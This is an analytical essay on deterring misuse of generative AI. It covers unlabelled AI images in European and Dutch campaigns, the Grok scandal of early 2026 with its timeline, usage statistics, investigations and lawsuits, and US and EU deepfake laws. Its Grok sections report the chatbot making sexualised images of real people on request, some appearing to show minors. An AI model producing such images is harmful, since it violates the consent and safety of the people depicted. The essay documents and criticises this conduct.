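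Signatories may have kept to the deception ban, within its scope. None of these investigations describes a signatory fabricating a candidate's words. A European Commission report from June 2025 found that, with limited exceptions, highly manipulative deepfakes were not prominent in the campaign. Crude edits and real pictures with misleading captions were more typical. But parties that had not signed the code also mostly avoided such deepfakes, so little of this can be credited to the code.

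### What followed

DFRLab ended its article by wondering whether Identity and Democracy or its members would face any consequences. A year later the Commission's staff combined the work of DFRLab, AI Forensics and Alliance4Europe and counted at least 131 unlabelled items of AI content from the campaign. Most came from national parties in France, Belgium and Italy. The staff concluded that images without watermarks went against the code, though the code requires labels and only encourages watermarks. They reported no sanctions, and the code had provided for none.

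In the same election, France's data protection authority received 167 alerts and reprimanded four parties, mainly for sending texts and emails without the recipients' consent. A reprimand is a mild penalty, but it required an official body to examine a complaint and rule on it. Nobody had to do that when a party left a label off.

Neither DFRLab nor Romano and colleagues quote a reply from the parties. Rassemblement National and Lega could have answered that they had never signed and that posters have always exaggerated. Rassemblement National seems to have regarded AI as an ordinary campaign tool. Euronews, citing the French broadcaster BFMTV, reports that its candidates had received training since January 2024, with a booklet that suggested using AI for posters. The White House, by contrast, promised more memes. Exposure doesn't seem to punish a party that carries on without comment, but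 there is no sign that these parties enjoyed the criticism or used it to raise money.

Rassemblement National won 31.5% of the French vote in June, which shows only that unlabelled AI images did not ruin the party. It had led the polls for months. Reconquête posted nearly five times as many AI images and won about 5.5%, while Lega fell to about 9% in Italy from 34% in 2019. Someone could use these results to argue either that the images won votes or that they lost them, depending on the party they chose.

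After the exposure, Romano and colleagues found no AI images on Rassemblement National's accounts in the campaign for the French parliamentary election, which began just as DFRLab published its findings. The party may have become more careful, but it is at least as likely that the images were part of the "Europe without them" campaign and stopped when it ended.

The code made the misconduct easier to name and supplied a standard even for parties outside it. DFRLab could put the broken promise in its headline material and quote the exact clause, which is a stronger charge than saying that labels would have been desirable. Alliance4Europe flagged Salvini's posts as a possible infringement, and the Commission's staff later applied the same clause to Lega's images.

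The code mattered very little, mainly because shaming could do little to Identity and Democracy, the European party that broke it. Identity and Democracy depended on its member parties and had almost no voters of its own. Its members were campaigning with the same kind of pictures and had no reason to object. The voters who might have objected were choosing between national parties, which the code did not bind. Any disapproval from those voters therefore carried almost no weight in the net audience reaction that Identity and Democracy faced.

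A signatory also had a practical reason to leave labels off. If European voters dislike AI disclaimers as much as the viewers in the American experiments did, a party that honoured the code accepted a penalty that rivals who had not signed avoided. Some signatories did take the duty seriously. The European Free Alliance, a group of regionalist parties, told the Commission that it had labelled its AI content, and the European Greens had written their own code for AI and platforms such as TikTok. These alliances probably had members and voters who would have minded a breach, and the same self-selection makes the companies' accord hard to judge.

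### Pledges between national rivals

The obvious remedy is to have the parties that run the campaigns sign a code, and some countries have arrangements of this kind. Several parties in Luxembourg signed what the Commission's staff call a gentleman's agreement to campaign fairly. One reported that it had circulated the pledge among its staff, politicians and candidates, and that it also followed the European code. Slovakia has a voluntary ethical code for campaigns, published online, but no official body backs it. A Czech party told the Commission that it followed its own code, built on "decency and national pride".

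An agreement between direct competitors has an advantage that the European code lacked. If one party in a small country breaks the agreement, its rivals, who face it in every debate, can stop complying too. This threat can work even if voters don't care about the breach. It is weaker when an important rival hasn't signed, because the signatories must then choose between restraint and responding in kind. The Commission's account lists no AI rules in the Luxembourg agreement and gives no evidence of how well the signatories kept it, so the case for this advantage rests on reasoning alone.

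### The municipal elections of 2026

By 2026 far more parties were using AI images, but labels were still rare. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) repeated the French study for that year's March municipal elections, using posts from the competing parties' official accounts from mid-January to mid-March. Most of the AI content had no label, even where the file carried a hidden mark such as Google's SynthID. The platforms could have checked for such marks automatically, so difficulty detecting AI content can't explain all the missing labels. The study also found AI replacing handmade material, including both cartoon-like and realistic images.

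AI Forensics found the heaviest use "on the right and far right", naming Renaissance and Reconquête, along with a single case from the Communist Party. That label is debatable for Renaissance, Macron's party, which most people place in the centre. Two years earlier, in 2024, AI Forensics had found no AI images on Renaissance's accounts, while opponents were circulating AI pictures of the party's founder. Renaissance had since become one of the most prominent users.

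Cheaper and better tools could explain this even if standards have not declined. Most of the new uses may also be harmless. The abstract of *L’IA dans les élections municipales 2026*, a French research brief, separates legitimate uses, such as poster design and chatbots that explain a manifesto, from confirmed abuses, including defamatory deepfakes and fake grassroots support. But on Bicchieri's account of norms, each party that omits the label makes it easier for the next one to do so, and voters may gradually stop expecting it.

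The University of Amsterdam's *New campaign tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) covers parties and candidates in 30 Dutch municipalities on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, as well as national party accounts and some influencers, before the local elections of March 2026. Nine in ten AI-made items had no label or disclosure. The researchers expected EU law to require labels from that August, but labelling was still voluntary during this campaign. Dutch parties already had some experience with voluntary rules from their own 2021 code, which International IDEA drew on when it drafted the European one.

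## Grok's sexualised images: condemnation, user growth and regulation

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress strangers in photographs, and Grok posted the sexualised images. Some appeared to show children. X had signed the technology companies' accord, but the accord and the European parties' code dealt with elections, so neither applied. Governments around the world condemned the images within days, and over the same days Grok climbed the app charts. xAI restricted the tool on 9 January and again on 14 January, but researchers were still finding abusive images in March.

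### Two weeks in January

xAI opened Grok's image tools to all users in December, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why this changed so much. Until then, someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person had to find a specialised tool, upload a photograph, make the image in private and publish it somewhere else. On X the photograph was often already there, and Grok answered the request with a public post.

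That publicity should have helped deterrence. Grok's own account had posted the images where anyone could see them, so critics could show whose product was responsible without a detector or a leaked file. And hardly anyone defends sexualised pictures of children. But it was still unclear whether the people who objected could withdraw anything xAI needed.

Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, kept a running record of what governments did. Together with the dates in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026), it gives this sequence:

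| January 2026 | Governments and lawmakers | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Paris prosecutors confirm an investigation. India gives X 72 hours to report on its response. | |
| 5 | The European Commission calls the images illegal. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, demands an explanation. | |
| 8 | The Commission orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year. | |
| 9 | Ofcom's deadline for an answer expires. Three US senators write to Apple and Google. | X limits Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users. |
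| 10–11 | Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia does. | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation. | |
| 13 | Malaysia announces legal action. | |
| 14 | California's governor asks the state's attorney general to investigate. | X stops Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too. xAI blocks such images where they are illegal. |

### How many images

The most common estimate is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including thousands that appeared to involve minors. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) repeats this estimate in a note on the European investigation. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number showing child sexual abuse at at least 23,000. Both figures seem to come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group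 that has long criticised X.

Vergnolle treats the 23,000 images as illegal abuse material, which may be too simple. Australia's online safety regulator reviewed some of the child-related examples reported to it and found that they did not meet the country's legal definition. The figure is better read as a count of images that appeared to sexualise a child, since the number that were illegal would differ from country to country.

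Molla reports in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings* that deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. Her figure covers all sexualised images, including any of invented people or of users themselves.

### Jokes, then blame

Musk at first laughed off the trend, according to Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026). Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), a hostile commentary, says he played into the trend and promoted it. Musk then blamed users, likening them to people who upload illegal content. X said it removed such content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police where necessary.

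Like Musk, Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, said that users and not X were responsible, though the *Irish Examiner* described this as a break with his colleagues in government. Someone who asks for a degrading picture of a classmate does wrong, whoever owns the tool. But a user who uploads a picture already has it, whereas these pictures did not exist until Grok made and posted them. Comparing requests to Grok with uploads therefore treats xAI as a host, when it was closer to the maker of the pictures.

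On 14 January, Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, "not real ones", to the standard of an R-rated film, and that this would vary in other regions according to their laws (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Most of his critics would accept that limit in principle.

The argument was also about free speech, over which Musk and European governments had already clashed. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, welcomed the restrictions and added, "Free speech is not the freedom to violate consent." Some customers, though, were attracted to Grok because it had fewer restrictions. Virginia notes in its lawsuit that xAI had advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems refuse. Criticism from Brussels may have made Grok more appealing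 to these customers. But people who want a chatbot that swears can still be appalled by what Grok did to photographs of women and children.

### Whether notoriety won users

Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to data from the firm Apptopia in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Molla found a similar rise in Grok's app store rankings, though these count everyone who installed it for any reason.

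The later figures are much worse for xAI. Downloads of the Grok app peaked at more than 20 million in January and fell to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic data that Social Media Today cites from the *Wall Street Journal*. Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports Similarweb figures on how many people opened the app each day.

| Measure of Grok's popularity | Before | During the outcry | April 2026 |
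|---|---|---|---|
| US market share (Apptopia) | 14% | 17.8% | – |
| Rank in Apple's app store | 44th | 4th | – |
| Rank in Google's app store | 62nd | 13th | – |
| Monthly downloads (AppMagic) | – | over 20 million | 8.3 million |
| Rank among chatbot apps by daily users (Similarweb) | – | 2nd | 5th |

Apptopia's January market share figures were 52.9% for ChatGPT, 29.4% for Google's Gemini and 17.8% for Grok. These add up to 100.1%, as do the figures for January 2025, so the "market" seems to include only these three products and not Claude or any other chatbot. Grok's share of all chatbot use must therefore have been smaller than 17.8%.

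Grok was also growing before the scandal. From 1.9% in January 2025, its share rose by an average of about 1.1 points a month until December, then by 3.8 points in the month of the scandal. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, suspected that promotion on X was the main reason for the growth. X gives Grok a place on its navigation bar and includes it in some paid subscriptions. Such promotion explains a steady rise well, but it explains a sudden jump only if X promoted Grok harder in January. The new image editor could have caused the jump by itself, since most people who try such a tool want to do something harmless with it.

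If the scandal did bring in users, some were probably curious about a product in the news, while others may have wanted to make the images that the news was condemning. The second group is more troubling, because every report that Grok would do what other chatbots refuse advertised it to them. In the formula for the actor's payoff, their business is part of the gain from the breach, and exposure increased that gain.

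The fall after January fits this explanation, since xAI had by then restricted the images and ended free use of the tool on X. Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* attributes much of the growth to the feature that made explicit deepfakes. But downloads usually fall after a rush, because people who already have an app don't download it again, and rival chatbots were growing quickly that spring. None of the figures separates users by what they did with Grok, so it is unknown how much of the rise or the fall was due to the scandal.

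Whatever its cause, the gain in users did not last. Grok had fewer users in April than at the start of the year, according to Similarweb. In a Recon Analytics survey of 260,000 Americans, cited by Republic World, only 0.174% (about 450 respondents) paid for Grok in the second quarter.

xAI was losing money and needed investors as well as customers, and the scandal did not visibly hurt it there either. In early February, Musk's space company SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. However, Musk ran both companies, so the price tells us little about what an independent buyer would have paid. Vergnolle links to a *Le Monde* report from March, according to which French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. They would have to prove intent, and jokes about a trend are thin evidence of a plan to profit from it.

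xAI did not sound chastened. At a staff meeting in February, which it posted on X, an executive boasted that the company's tool had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, six times the figure Google had reported for its own. The total probably includes many images that nobody posted, and the executive did not say how many showed real people.

### What made xAI change the tool

For a week, condemnation changed little. A Commission spokesperson called the images "appalling" and "disgusting" on 5 January, and newspapers published new examples, but everyone could still use the tool. Legal demands accompanied the condemnation, so their effects can't be fully separated. India's notice and the French investigation date from 2 January, before most of the outcry.

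The first restriction, which limited the tool to subscribers, came on the day Ofcom's deadline expired and the day after the Commission's order to keep documents. It preceded the bans in Indonesia and Malaysia by one and two days, though OPB's account presents it as a response to them. It was a weak response that also suited xAI commercially, and Virginia later alleged that it had simply made the abuse "profitable". Its one real merit was that subscribers leave payment details, so an abuser should be easier to trace, much as the voice company ElevenLabs can trace a cloned voice to an account.

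The second restriction looks more like a response to law. xAI said it was blocking images of people in skimpy clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming them, and Musk's post also referred to regional laws. A company worried mainly about its reputation would have little reason to limit the block to those jurisdictions, because the images humiliate victims just as much elsewhere. The restriction on X itself was broader. PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* quotes the announcement that the ban on editing real people into revealing clothing "applies to all users, including paid subscribers".

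xAI probably also worried about losing access to users. It lost some immediately when Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access, and Malaysia's regulator said it would lift its block only once there were effective safeguards. Ofcom threatened a larger loss. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), says it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site. All this happened within five days, and outsiders can't know which part worried xAI's managers most.

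The app stores do not seem to have forced the change. In their letter of 9 January, the three senators asked Apple and Google to enforce terms of service that seem to ban such images. Both companies left X and Grok in their stores, although Apple had removed Tumblr in 2018 over sexualised images of children, and both had removed smaller AI apps for sexually exploitative content. Musk's company had sued Apple the previous year, alleging that it favoured ChatGPT in its store, so Apple may have feared that removing Grok would help his case. Apple or Google could also have applied pressure privately. Payment firms were involved only in that a British court might one day order them to withdraw their services.

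Shame may still have helped by giving regulators a reason to hurry. Terman's point that criticism from allies is harder to dismiss also applies, since Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the images "unacceptable" and a clear violation of a law he had sponsored. But he objected to them as illegal, and X's promise to remove them encouraged him.

X's record on complaints also suggests that it responds to legal risk. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported images to X, some as non-consensual nudity and some as copyright breaches. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright but removed none of those reported as nudity within three weeks. A platform that ignores copyright complaints risks a lawsuit, and in 2024 X ran far less risk by ignoring reports of non-consensual nudity. Legal pressure has limits, and an anonymous forum has much less for a court to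 seize than X does. Fontana and colleagues also cite a study of three forums where people make fake sexual images, on which a new American law did not reduce activity.

### What remained after January

In early February, Reuters found that the curbs had stopped Grok's account on X from producing near-nude images of real people, but that the chatbot itself still produced them when reporters asked.

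Fontana and colleagues made the fullest measurement of how often Grok produced intimate images of real people on request. In late 2025 they asked X for data under the Digital Services Act, the European law on large platforms, but X declined. So they set up ten accounts that checked Grok's public replies at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026, which they admit probably broke X's rules. They collected about 2 million conversations and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and a researcher read each flagged conversation. In 1,526 cases, or 3.05% of the 50,041, the user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. Without the 57 cases in which users said the picture was of themselves, the share is 2.94%.

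That makes about 41 confirmed cases a day in only a sample of Grok's public replies. The cases continued throughout the five weeks, and on one day they passed 6% of image conversations. A single researcher did the final check to spare colleagues from seeing the images, and in a smaller test three researchers had sometimes disagreed about what counted as intimate. The true share could therefore be somewhat higher or lower.

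This 3% is not directly comparable with Oh's 85%, because Oh counted all sexualised images, while Fontana and colleagues counted only the requests for sexualised images of real people that Grok fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues also have no figures from before the restrictions, and they decline to say whether the abuse rose or fell. It probably fell a great deal, but the two figures do not show that the restrictions nearly solved the problem. Fontana and colleagues found cases on X after Reuters had reported that Grok's account had stopped producing such images, possibly because their definition included images that were sexualised without being near-nude. The safeguards could also have weakened between the two tests.

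About 81% of the people in the images appeared to be women or girls. Nearly a quarter were private individuals, although that figure is uncertain because the model's classifications of people's public roles matched the researchers' only 52% of the time. These victims can do the least damage to xAI's reputation, since few newspapers will write about any one of them. Musk was among the public figures users targeted most often.

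The nine most active of the 839 people behind the 1,526 cases were responsible for a fifth of them. X could have prevented those cases by suspending the nine, unless they had opened new accounts. If the January limit was working, all 839 were paying subscribers, so X had their payment details. Being easy to trace seems to have deterred them very little, perhaps because they did not expect X to act.

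### Investigations and lawsuits

Eleven months after the scandal, neither of the two main European regulators has ruled on it. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal case on 26 January to decide whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that the outcome was still open. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok is a separate product, but Vergnolle considers it, under the law, either part of X or a system related to it.

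Politics makes the Commission's decision harder. When the case opened, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) noted that it risked criticism from the White House. In September the American government joined Musk's challenge to a separate €120 million fine on X for breaking transparency rules, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. But X sometimes cooperates with the Commission, which in July approved the company's plan for complying with European rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

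Ofcom has narrowed its investigation. Digital Policy Alert records that on 3 February Ofcom found that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, which left only X. Ofcom then tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. On 14 October it dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, because X had promptly fixed a gap in its age checks after Ofcom pointed it out. Ofcom is still investigating X's duty to protect people from illegal content and has made no provisional finding.

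A platform that waits for an outcry and then changes just enough to end its breach can also escape Ofcom's strongest power, though not a fine. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's online safety director, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that only while a breach continues can Ofcom start seeking a court order requiring payment firms or internet providers to cut off a platform. He suggested that Parliament remove this condition.

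In the United States, private victims were the first to go to court, when a group of women brought a proposed class action against xAI in California over sexual deepfakes of them. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that in July a federal judge let them keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. Such fear also hinders naming and shaming, which depends on someone coming forward to complain. In September a judge refused xAI's request to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI uses Grok's abusive images to train Grok further.

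xAI has gone to court as well. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports. The suit is consistent with Musk's claim that users are responsible, and it might deter some of them. xAI also tried to stop a Minnesota law that since 1 August has banned apps and websites that let people make such images, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). A federal judge refused to block the law on 4 September, although the Justice Department had taken the company's side, as Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports. A similar ban took effect in the European Union on 2 December.

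On 23 November Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both states' attorneys general are Democrats. Virginia's, Jay Jones, alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to win users and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". X's safety team replied the same day that X and Grok prohibit sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people without their consent. It said users had deliberately got around the safeguards and the company had since tightened them.

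The states rely on consumer protection law, so much of their case concerns what the companies told the public. In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, published by the Virginia Attorney General's Office, Jones says that "false reassurances" misled millions of Virginians with X accounts about the safety of their images. The disputed statements include X's January announcement that it had curbed the images. If Virginia wins, a company could have to pay for promises it made in response to a scandal, at up to $2,500 for each wilful violation.

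That would make false reassurance riskier for companies, but it would also give them a reason to promise less. Oregon partly avoids this problem by arguing in its suit that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, whatever the companies had said about it. Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations.

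## Restraints that do not depend on shame

Legal orders and blocked access probably did more than public disgust to make xAI restrict Grok. Politicians who lose nothing from exposure, or gain from it, can still face fines, lose a supplier or fall out with their own supporters. An actor's payoff is *B* + *pR*, where *B* is the gain, *p* is the chance of exposure and *R* is the net audience reaction. A legal penalty subtracts a further term. A platform that refuses the material reduces *B*, critics on the actor's own side reduce *R*, and journalists who ignore a provocation reduce *p*.

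### Deepfake laws in the 2026 campaign

Write *q* for the chance that a court or regulator imposes a penalty and *F* for its size. The payoff becomes

*B* + *p* × *R* − *q* × *F*.

Supporters' approval doesn't reduce a fine, but a fine has little effect if nobody expects to pay it. If an authority penalised 30% of breaches, a fine of about 7 would deter the illustrative politician, whose payoff is 2.08 at a 0.9 chance of exposure. If it penalised 5%, the fine would have to exceed about 42.

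About 31 American states regulate political deepfakes, and at least 28 require a disclosure, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). In the autumn of 2026, several candidates tried to use the law, or at least the threat of it, against their opponents.

In August, Derrick Van Orden, a Republican running for Congress in Wisconsin, posted an AI video in which his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, seems to say that she wants to exploit "as much corruption as possible" and give free healthcare to "every illegal alien". She had never said so. Her lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that carries no penalty of its own. He replied publicly with an AI video of a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist". If his followers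 enjoy the quarrel, the letter only gave him another chance to entertain them.

In September, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a complaint based on a criminal law against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. His campaign had shown an AI version of her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". A spokesperson called the video "obvious parody", and the campaign later removed the advertisements. The complaint may have influenced that decision, but the campaign could also have finished running them.

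The Texas law applies only in the 30 days before an election, and only to material intended to influence the result. Goodwin argues that the 30 days should run back from the start of early voting. On the more natural reading, they run back from election day, so the period began in early October 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project had already counted just under $80 million of that year's AI advertising nationally by early September, more than 40% of the final total. In North Carolina, where a Democratic challenger sent a similar letter to the state senator Michael Lee, no law prohibits AI in campaign advertisements.

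### The Montana ruling

The main American objection to these laws is that they restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than almost any other kind. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* describes a Montana case. A political committee called Accountability in State Government sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under the state's 2025 deepfake law, and the commissioner of political practices, Chris Gallus, wrote to the committee that he was investigating. In May 2026, the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, sued.

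On 16 September Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against them while the case continues. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that this cleared the way for advertisements they had planned for the general election. Gallus had said he would dismiss the complaints, but Watters held that this did not settle the matter.

The judge accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections. But she found that the law restricts speech according to its content and viewpoint, and that it failed strict scrutiny, which requires such a law to be narrowly tailored to its purpose. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) notes that the law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI content. Requiring labels on attacks but not on praise invites the objection that a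 law discriminates by viewpoint. A law that required the same label on every realistic fake might do better in court.

The order is preliminary and protects only the committee and Bartel, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else. But any campaign with a lawyer now has reason to expect that it could escape a penalty too, which lowers *q* in other states with similar laws.

### Europe's labelling duty

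Under European Union law, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has had to label it since 2 August 2026. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). The European parties' code of 2024 asked for similar labels but gave nobody the power to rule on a complaint. The legal duty also reduces the disadvantage that an honest party accepted under the code, because its rivals must print the same unwelcome disclaimer.

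The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as a deepfake, though they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. A deepfake is an image, sound or video made or altered by AI that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. On that reading, a realistic picture of bearded men burning copies of Dante probably needs a label even though it shows no real person, while a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

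The test applies whether or not the maker meant to deceive. The maker has to consider everyone who could foreseeably see the material, including children and older people who are easier to fool. This weakens a Republican consultant's defence of the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, that regular internet users would recognise a meme. The maker does not have to consider people who receive a copy through unforeseeable channels, but a post on a public account already has a very wide foreseeable audience.

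The disclosure rule is lighter for satire. The European Commission gives the example of an altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. Its maker still has to disclose that AI was used, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The satire has to be evident, and ambiguous images need the ordinary label. The exception therefore doesn't help someone who wants some viewers to laugh at an image and others to believe it.

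Platforms that only host a deepfake don't have to label it under these rules, though the Commission encourages them to preserve any marks. Since 2 December, companies have also had to put machine-readable marks in the output of AI generators that were already on the market in August. Parties can't rely on such a mark instead of a label, because viewers can't see it. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

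It is too early to say whether parties will comply. Before the duty took effect, researchers at the University of Amsterdam found that nine in ten AI-made items in the Dutch municipal campaign had no label. If they repeat the count at the next election, they can use this figure as a baseline.

### The ban on nudification apps

The EU's ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it applies to providers who intend a system to make such material. It also applies when the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Users break the law only if they use a system to make such material.

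Elon Musk argued that the users who requested the images were to blame for them. In the second situation, the company is also responsible, because it has to anticipate misuse, including attempts to get around its safeguards. The EU lists refusal training, filters on prompts and images, and abuse detection among the measures a provider could take.

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its annual turnover, and that national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers. These authorities can also take a product off the European market, according to Euronews. Both penalties work even on a company whose customers don't mind the scandal, and the second also stops it from selling the product to customers in Europe.

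European lawmakers answered the free-speech objection by keeping the ban narrow. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and only where someone uses AI to increase the nudity or make the sexual activity more explicit. It excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, but still covers realistic bodies in absurd settings, such as on the moon.

The ban leaves out much of what upset people in January. It covers only material that shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it usually does not cover a picture that puts a classmate in a bikini without her consent. X's restriction of 14 January, which stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, goes further than the ban. X could therefore relax that restriction somewhat without breaking the ban, though other laws might still apply. The ban also does little about anonymous operators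 outside Europe who have no turnover that an authority can find.

### Who would use these powers

An authority that can punish deceptive fakes can also harass satirists, and mocked politicians are the people most likely to complain. In Montana, candidates complained about a group campaigning against them. Conventus Law, commenting on a draft of the European guidelines, notes that someone who shares a deepfake of the local mayor to criticise policy can't claim the exemption for personal use. An official could then send a letter to someone who shared an unlabelled joke about the mayor, and some people would stop making such jokes.

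Enforcement also depends on officials whom politicians appoint or fund. A government that posts fakes itself is unlikely to pursue its own press office, but it might pursue the opposition's. The safest laws therefore require a label instead of removal, apply to praise and attacks alike, and let an independent court review each decision. Even those safeguards would be slow in the last week of a campaign.

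A penalty can also help a politician whose supporters reward norm-breaking, because he can tell them that the establishment is persecuting him. Suppose a fine raises his supporters' reaction from +4 to +6. Their reaction has a weight of 0.60, so he gains 1.2 before subtracting the fine. A fine of 1 would leave him 0.2 better off, but a fine of 10 would leave him 8.8 worse off. Token penalties are therefore the worst way to deter such an actor, and an authority that can impose nothing larger might do better to leave him alone.

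Public anger makes badly aimed laws more likely. In the experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, people who read about faked campaign videos became more supportive of halting AI development but did not think less of the party responsible. Legislators who follow that mood will write rules about the technology, which would burden a candidate who uses AI to translate a leaflet and ignore one who deceives voters with ordinary editing. The European nudification ban avoids this problem by prohibiting particular ways of selling and using AI systems while leaving developers free to build systems capable of nudification.

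### Three forums after a new law

A law may have no effect if nobody enforces it. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones, and required platforms to remove them on request. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake pornography of real people, shut down.

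Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on 4chan and two other forums. They compared each section devoted to such images with a mix of the same site's other pornographic sections, weighted to match the section's activity before the law passed. They then treated the gap between the section and the mix as the effect of the two events. To see how easily such a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the calculation for the other sections as if the law had affected them.

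| Forum | What they counted | Average weekly gap after 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Website A | Posts in the deepfake section | +737 |
| Website A | Newly active contributors there | +111 |
| Website B | Posts tagged as AI-generated | +103 |
| Website B | Newly active contributors of such posts | +11 |
| Website B | Posts tagged as fakes | +17 (could be chance) |
| Website B | Posts tagged as celebrities | −65 (could be chance) |
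| 4chan | Posts on a board for adult requests | +3,294 |

The 4chan gap is nearly a third of the board's average weekly traffic. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86.1% were requests for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. The 4chan result is statistically the weakest of the increases because, with only ten sections to compare, even the largest gap had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance.

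Former MrDeepfakes users must account for some of the new activity, but they can hardly account for all of it. That site received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, though it was probably busier towards the end. The gap on Website A alone is more than five times that average.

The study's data rule out a large fall in activity fairly well, but they don't show that the law increased abuse. Activity on Website A began to climb in mid-March, before the House vote and around the time a British online safety deadline took effect. The comparison sections also don't depend on AI, so better image generators released that summer would have widened the gap even without the law.

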